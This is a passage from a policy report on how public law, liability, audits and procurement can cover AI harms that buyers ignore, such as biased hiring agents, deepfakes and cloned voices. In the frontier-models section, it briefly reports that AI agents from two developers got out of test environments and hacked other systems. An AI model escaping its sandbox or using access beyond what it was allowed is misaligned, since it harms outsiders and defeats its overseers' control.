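| Virginia HB 797 | Study only | Claim unchanged | Claim unchanged |
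| Great American AI Act | Draft; part introduced as a bill | Might be unable to sue a verifier | Might lose state protections for three years |

### Do voluntary rules weaken support for law?

Private certificates could also replace public protection without changing anyone's legal claim, by persuading people that no law is needed. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). In survey experiments with voters, activists and government officials, they told some participants that companies had adopted modest voluntary environmental programs. This reduced support for stricter government regulation in all three groups, and did so most when every company in the industry had joined.

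An industry that wants to avoid a law therefore has reason to adopt a mild standard together. AI vendors could weaken support for a law this way without intending to. If nearly every hiring vendor held an AIUC-1 certificate, a legislator might conclude that somebody was already checking for bias. But Malhotra and colleagues measured opinions about the environment just after people had read about a program. They didn't follow any bill through a legislature, where lobbying, scandals and elections also matter. Weaker support for a strict law isn't always harmful, since a voluntary program may achieve much of the same benefit at lower cost.

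A voluntary measure may also weaken support for a law less when people know how little the measure does. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019) that support for the tax fell when people could also choose a milder policy of enrolling households in green electricity by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers made clear how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. A certificate that plainly stated on its first page that nobody had compared rejection rates might do less to discourage a law on the subject.

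Private rules have sometimes prepared the way for public ones. In 1905, a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The state soon wrote boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers then published a model code that states across the country adopted as law. Private experts supplied technical detail that legislators lacked, as insurers did when they helped write fire codes. However, explosions are hard to ignore, and they usually destroy the factory owner's building as well as killing workers.

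Borrowed rules can also become outdated. In 1971 OSHA, the new federal workplace safety agency, adopted about 400 limits on workers' exposure to chemicals, mostly from a list by a private association of industrial hygienists. This gave workers legal protection far sooner than writing each limit from scratch would have. But the association kept revising its list, while most of OSHA's limits have stayed the same. OSHA tried to update hundreds of them at once in 1989, but a federal court threw out the new limits. If a state wrote the July 2026 wording of AIUC-1 into law, it would lose the quarterly revisions, one of the standard's main advantages. California's law avoids this by requiring the responsible agency to review its criteria regularly.

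### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Supporters of IVOs, including Hadfield and Freedman, share the worry about displacement. Freedman's organization, Fathom, sponsored SB 813 and proposes to address the worry by putting private verifiers under public control. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom op-ed in the Washington Examiner, argues that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. By licensing verifiers, a state could at least remove those that mislead the public, which no buyer can do.

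The philanthropic group Omidyar Network told California's legislators that the state would set the outcomes it wanted and independent experts would verify them. That is the best version of the idea, and it would address the lack of democratic input into standards written by vendors and their customers. But the signed law sets criteria for verifiers and does not specify the outcomes. A verifier could meet every requirement without ever examining how an AI hiring agent treats people with employment gaps.

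Critics doubt that the audits can carry so much legal weight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously difficult to build. Its companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that badly designed schemes could overlook the harms that affect people most and "do more to protect AI companies than people". This criticism applies most strongly to Ohio's bill, under which a weak evaluation could defeat an injured person's claim, whereas California's law would let that person challenge the evaluation in court.

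Legal effect can also create demand for certificates regardless of their quality. From 1975, American securities regulators used credit ratings from approved agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. Investors then needed the ratings for regulatory reasons as well as for information. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. An Ohio vendor would have a similar reason to want verification, since even an uninformative audit would reduce its legal risk.

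Supporters can reply that legislators won't require audits until they trust the auditors, and California's experience gives this some support. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by July 2026 lawmakers had proposed audit requirements in several AI bills but enacted none. Trade groups had complained that AI auditors lacked common standards and professional oversight, and the committee concluded that this was the main obstacle. A register and approved verifiers would remove one of the industry's objections.

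AB 1018, one of the pending bills, would test that argument. It would require developers of AI systems used in consequential decisions to hire independent auditors and publish a summary of the findings. Vendors can now choose audits that suit their customers, but under the bill California's new auditors would have to examine systems like the screening agent whether or not an employer asked. In July the bill was still waiting for a vote in the state senate.

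## Public duties, liability and redress for harms buyers do not pay to prevent

Governments can get the home-care company's screening agent tested for bias by raising the company's pass-through share, the part of rejected applicants' losses that the company bears, until the $10,000 test is worth buying. They can also order the test or have an official run it, whether or not the company would find it worth buying. Governments have passed laws of both kinds, but many are new, some haven't taken effect, and each covers only some of the people whom buyers overlook.

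### What European law gives a rejected applicant

Under the EU's AI Act, an employer that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them it is doing so. Article 86 adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role when a decision seriously affects someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The act doesn't give a rejected job applicant the right to have a person reconsider the decision. EU data protection law has given that right since 2018, but generally only when software alone made the decision. An employer whose recruiter clicks "confirm" on every rejection may claim that a person decided. Neither an explanation nor a review compensates the applicant for lost wages, so she would still have to sue to recover them.

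Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the notice duty starts on December 2, 2027, along with the main duties on hiring software. The omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation, so on paper that right has applied since August 2, 2026. But the omnibus largely exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the main duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore argue that an applicant rejected today has no right to an explanation. One copy sold before the deadline exempts every later copy of the same model, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Vendors update AI agents often, so the exemption may not last long, but it still gives them some reason to leave a flawed agent unchanged.

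Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products. The complainant does not need a contract with the vendor or proof of loss, so a union could complain for applicants who never learned that an AI system had scored them. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it does not have to give the complainant a ruling or compensation. If it finds a breach, it can order the vendor to correct or withdraw the system. It can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's rights.

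For the screening agent, Article 77 may matter more. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a vendor's documents through the market surveillance authority. If the documents aren't enough to tell whether the system discriminates, they can ask the authority to organize a technical test. An official could then send the agent pairs of CVs that differ only in an employment gap, even if no employer wanted to know the result. The effect will depend largely on how often equality bodies ask and whether the authorities have testers.

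Some organizations must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain, and send the results to the regulator. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It may cover the home-care company, because care for the elderly is often a public service. It would not cover a supermarket that rents the same agent, though the supermarket's applicants face the same errors.

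The act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover does not include failing to do the impact assessment or denying the right to an explanation. Each country sets its own penalties for these.

The omnibus did remove one obstacle to testing. To learn whether an agent disfavors Black or disabled applicants, testers need to know which applicants are Black or disabled, and EU law restricts the use of ethnic and health data. Vendors and employers may now use such data to find and correct bias if no other data will do and they follow strict safeguards. The omnibus doesn't require anyone to look for bias, though vendors of high-risk systems will have to check their data for it once their duties start.

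### Discrimination law and the vendor

American discrimination law can apply to the vendor as well as the employer. In July 2024 the judge in Derek Mobley's case allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed their screening to its software. A plaintiff doesn't always have to prove intent to discriminate, because a practice that excludes far more people from one protected group can be unlawful unless the employer justifies it. Such claims raise the pass-through share of the vendor, the company best placed to run the test, since one suit can cover applicants to many of its customers.

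The law protects groups such as women and older workers, but not people with employment gaps. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 30% of the women and 10% of the men have a gap. The agent invites 30% of applicants without a gap and 15% of those with one.

| | Without a gap | With a gap | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 210 of 700 | 45 of 300 | 255 (25.5%) |
| Men | 270 of 900 | 15 of 100 | 285 (28.5%) |

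Women's rate is 89% of men's. American regulators usually become suspicious when the ratio is below 80%, so an agent that halves the chances of everyone with a gap would pass their rule of thumb. A court might still accept statistical proof that women did worse, but with 2,000 applicants the difference could be chance. The vendor's pooled records from many employers could show whether it is.

Enforcement also depends on who is in office. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases that don't involve intent. Applicants can still sue, and states can set stricter rules. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, and it treats a company's bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence. These rules should help applicants win some cases they would otherwise lose.

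Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18 of them. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs do, so nobody could tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

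Even full compliance wouldn't catch everything, since the audits don't cover age, disability or employment gaps.

Other places have mostly declined to copy the city. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) follows selected bills in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia. Three New York bills on AI in housing, which would have required annual tests for unequal effects on protected groups, all failed. A Massachusetts bill that would have given a company's chatbot the same legal force as an employee, the principle that helped Jake Moffatt against Air Canada, also failed. By August 3, the enacted measures in the tracker all concerned AI developers or verification organizations, and none fell under consumer protection, employment or health care, although California's legislature was still in session.

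### Consumers: injuries, lost money and chatbots

The elderly client hurt by an unqualified carer will soon have a stronger claim in Europe. The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must apply the new version to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, however the vendor delivers it, so an injured European need not argue that point, which OpenAI and the families suing it in San Francisco dispute. She has to show that a defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless.

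The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Contract terms can't exclude this liability. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable even if another firm built the underlying model.

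A claim under the directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive also wouldn't cover Moffatt's airfare, a rejected applicant's lost wages or the $15,000 that Sharon Brightwell lost to an apparent voice clone, and it doesn't treat discrimination or a loss of privacy as damage in itself. The pass-through share therefore rises for bodily harm but stays the same for the harms that make up most of an applicant's loss.

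A second directive would have covered some of these by helping people prove fault when AI caused harm, including harm to their fundamental rights. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, argues for a new attempt in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that centrist parties that normally vote together are split over the idea. One Green member argued for liability by comparing harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, which no one would call innovative.

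Consumer-protection agencies can act even when no victim can prove a loss. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can stop a practice that causes substantial injury consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless its benefits outweigh the harm. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. The systems Rite Aid had bought wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, more often in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods, and the FTC said the chain hadn't checked their accuracy. The case shows that a public body can hold a buyer responsible for failing to test a system. But Rite Aid had used the software from 2012 to 2020, the order came three years later, and the shoppers received no money from it.

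States have started to set duties for companion chatbots, which have no business buyer. Since January 2026, California has required operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to software. Families can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which helps when a loss is hard to price. New York has similar rules, which its attorney general enforces. Two other California bills would require independent child-safety audits, with reports to the attorney general. By August, each had passed one house, and an Illinois bill that included twice-yearly audits had failed.

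It is too early to know whether these duties prevent deaths. California operators don't have to start reporting their crisis referrals to the state until July 2027.

### Deepfakes and cloned voices

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The person in the picture doesn't need an account, contract or lawyer to make a request, but she has to find the image first, and only the FTC can penalize a platform that ignores her. At the rate The New York Times measured in January, Grok would produce about 400,000 more sexualized images of women within that 48-hour window.

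The EU puts the duty to prevent sexual abuse imagery on whoever sells the image generator. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems made to create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A general-purpose system also breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Reasonable safeguards include filtering and correcting misuse that people report. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as the ninth prohibited practice, and fines for prohibited practices reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. X and xAI could ignore certification, but the ban applies to them as long as they serve Europe.

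Cloned voices are harder to address. The ban covers audio only if it is sexual, but another part of the AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic audio in a way that machines can detect. Companies with older systems had until December 2 to comply. Brightwell couldn't have heard such a mark on the telephone, though a phone company might one day scan for it. Criminals can also use software that leaves the mark out.

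A bystander may instead have a claim under EU data protection law, which lets anyone seek compensation, including for distress, when a company unlawfully uses their personal data. The former manager whose telephone number leaks with an applicant's CV could bring such a claim, but she would probably recover too little to pay a lawyer. Claims against AI developers over strangers' crimes remain difficult, and Brightwell's would be too.

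### Finding harms that no single buyer sees

The AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or 10 if someone died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring agent counts, and the regulator must pass such reports to equality bodies. But the deadline runs only from when the vendor or employer becomes aware of the incident, so the home-care company's vendor would have nothing to report unless somebody had compared the rejection rates.

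When a harm is visible, a reporting duty can let regulators penalize companies that fail to disclose it, as happened in American road safety. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports. It later paid the agency $1.5 million and paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. The crash data still doesn't include the miles each company's cars drove, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from it.

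A regulator needs records from several vendors to find applicants whom every employer rejects. The AI Act provides only part of this information. Vendors must monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, analyze how those systems interact with other AI systems. The act also creates a public database of high-risk systems, but only public bodies must register as users, so the database will list hiring agents without showing that forty home-care companies in one region rent the same one.

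The FTC already has a stronger tool, the power to order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies that offer companion chatbots. It could also order the largest hiring vendors to provide anonymized results for the same applicants across employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has long required large employers to report workforce figures by race and sex, so compulsory reporting isn't new to employment law, but those figures leave out the applicants employers rejected.

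Some harms leave no records at any company, just as many crimes never appear in police statistics. To count those crimes, the US government also interviews households, and it often finds that victims reported fewer than half of the violent ones to police. A similar survey could ask 2,000 job seekers each year how many applications they made and what came of them. If one in twenty got no interview anywhere, the survey's estimate would range from about 4% to 6%. The survey couldn't show that AI caused the rejections. To find out whether it did, a public body would have to combine the results with vendors' records or send test applications itself. Paying for this work wouldn't help any vendor sell more software.

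### Frontier models

Lawsuits can't make a developer pay more than it owns, so the pass-through share stays low for a disaster that kills thousands, whatever the liability rule. The public mechanisms for catastrophic harm therefore mostly bypass buyers. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially, reduce risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Developers run these tests themselves, and they can show compliance by following a code of practice. Under the code, they name the people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking each risk, and give them staff and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

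Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It starts by requesting documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access, including to source code. It can then require safeguards, or have the model restricted or withdrawn, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can set its own questions, whereas OpenAI chose which weeks METR's investigation of its agents covered.

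Companies that build products on a model have an explicit right to complain about its developer to the Commission's AI Office. Members of the public have to go through their national authority, which can ask the Commission to act.

A first test may come soon. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts research before a model goes on sale, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). The act's duty on the most capable models mentions risks from their "development", which favors the Commission, but the exemption is broadly worded. If the lawyers are right, this part of the law would not protect outsiders harmed during testing, such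 as the Philadelphia police.

In the United States, the closest equivalent is the Illinois law that requires annual outside audits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed federal legislation that would go much further. Developers would have to assess risks and submit to testing by outside evaluators working inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate.

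Sacks has a point about fixed costs, since embedded evaluators are a small expense for Anthropic and could be a serious one for a new competitor. A government with the power to block training could also block the wrong company. But the waiting period would burden the leading developers most, because only they have much stronger models to delay. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would also spare small entrants. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine each provision, but it doesn't justify rejecting them all.

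The current science limits what tests can show, whoever orders them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, the highest of which would let the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible. The Center for Democracy and Technology says that experts hardly agree on what the key risks are or how they might arise.

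### When the state is the buyer

A public buyer can ask for protections that a private buyer has no reason to want. A city council that pays the home-care company to look after residents can make a yearly comparison of rejection rates a condition of the contract. This requires no new law, and a vendor that runs the comparison for one council can sell the result to its other customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, especially in health and defense, and require the developer to carry explicit insurance for AI risks.

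The White House budget office set terms of this kind for federal agencies in April 2025. Agencies must test high-impact AI before they use it, assess its effects on people, and where appropriate offer those people human review and a way to appeal. Agencies can also waive these requirements for themselves.

Evidence on whether contract terms change private employers comes from a 1965 rule that required American federal contractors to take active steps to recruit minorities. Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) compared workplaces before and after the rule began to apply to them. Five years after it did, the Black share of employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and it kept rising after the workplace stopped being a contractor. The effect is modest but lasting, perhaps because companies had built new ways of screening applicants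 and kept them. The rule was an executive order, which any president can revoke, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Contract terms protect outsiders only when someone in government wants them protected, and public buyers can also gain from the harm. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to estimate welfare recipients' earnings by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. The government demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. A class action ended in a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. Like the insurer that saves money on a wrongful cutoff, the agency saved money when its software was wrong, so it had little reason to test the software.

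### The $10,000 test again

In the earlier example, the home-care company would buy the bias test if it expected to bear at least 22.5% of applicants' losses. Suppose one in ten wrongly rejected applicants finds out what happened, and half of those recover their loss. The pass-through share is then 5%. Notice and explanations might raise the proportion who find out to four in ten. Better evidence, such as preserved records or an official test, might raise the proportion of those who then recover their loss to six in ten. Together, these changes would raise the pass-through share to 24%, enough for the company to buy the test.

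| Rules in force | Pass-through share | Yearly worth of the test to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | $3,000 |
| Better evidence only | 6% | $3,400 |
| Notice and explanations only | 20% | $9,000 |
| Both | 24% | $10,600 |

The company pays only when both rights are in place. The figures are invented, but the effects of any rights that work one after another will multiply in this way, so a government that adopts only one may gain almost nothing.

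Suppose the law requires a vendor to run the test, which costs $10,000 a year, and its customers would pay $3,000 for the result. The vendor then saves $7,000 a year by skipping the test. The AI Act caps a small firm's fine for most breaches at 3% of turnover, or $60,000 for a vendor with sales of $2 million. At that maximum, the vendor will comply if its chance of being caught each year is more than about 12%. If the regulator inspects one vendor in fifty, the expected fine is $1,200, so the vendor is better off breaking the law. If the regulator can also withdraw the product, and this would cost the vendor $500,000 in lost sales, the expected penalty rises to $11,200, which is more than the vendor saves by skipping the test.

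An official can run the test without the company's agreement or a credible threat. The test costs taxpayers $10,000 and is worth $41,000 to the company and the applicants together. The result also gives applicants evidence for their own claims.

| Gap | Public mechanism | How it works on the buyer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal rejection rates | Discrimination suits against employers and vendors | Raises the share | Traits the law doesn't protect |
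| Unequal rejection rates | Official tests, compulsory audits | Bypasses the buyer | Systems that nobody inspects |
| No reason for a rejection | EU right to an explanation | Raises the share if she then sues | Compensation; possibly older systems |
| Injury from faulty software | EU product liability | Raises the vendor's share | Lost money and lost jobs |
| Children and companion chatbots | State duties, suits by families and attorneys general | No business buyer; raises the operator's own costs | States without such laws |
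| Sexual deepfakes | Removal within 48 hours, EU ban | Bypasses the buyer | Copies already in circulation |
| Cloned-voice fraud | Machine-readable marks | Bypasses the buyer | Criminals who use unmarked tools |
| The same people rejected everywhere | Compulsory studies, public surveys | Bypasses the buyer | Little, but no agency has ordered one for hiring |
| Catastrophic misuse or accidents | Commission evaluations, outside audits | Bypasses the buyer | Risks that testers can't yet measure |
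| Harm in public services | Purchasing terms | Changes what the buyer asks for | Cases where the state gains from the harm |

### Slow rules, thin expertise and small vendors

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its duties on hiring software will start in December 2027. On AIUC's quarterly schedule, a private standard could be revised about 26 times in that period. The European standards bodies missed their first deadline for the technical standards that vendors need, then missed an extended one in August 2025, and only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission hasn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because of the missing standards and the late arrival of national regulators.

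Commentators disagree about what the delay shows. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus bought time but made mostly cosmetic changes. In ALFIE's commentary *EU AI Act implementation*, the policy scholar Philip Haynes presents the same changes as an attempt to balance innovation and business against public protection, since they delay duties and give small organizations relief but also widen bans on deepfakes. Both accounts fit the text, and under either one the main duties do not yet apply when an applicant is rejected in 2026.

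Regulators also need people who can test an agent. The act requires member states to give their authorities enough staff with a deep understanding of AI, and to report on their resources every two years. Those people can earn more at the companies they would inspect, and private auditors also compete to hire them. The Commission must designate public testing facilities to help national authorities, which would at least let small countries share experts.

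Compliance costs fall more heavily on vendors with few customers. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification. A study it had commissioned put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, which a company that already has such a system does not pay. If setup costs €250,000, a vendor with 1,000 customers pays €250 per customer, and one with ten pays €25,000 per customer. Some small vendors will leave the market, and more employers will rent the same few agents, which makes it more likely that one agent's mistakes will shut the same person out everywhere.

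The omnibus extends some of the act's relief for small firms, including simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines, to somewhat larger ones. The lower caps weaken deterrence for firms that may also have too few assets to pay the people they harm.
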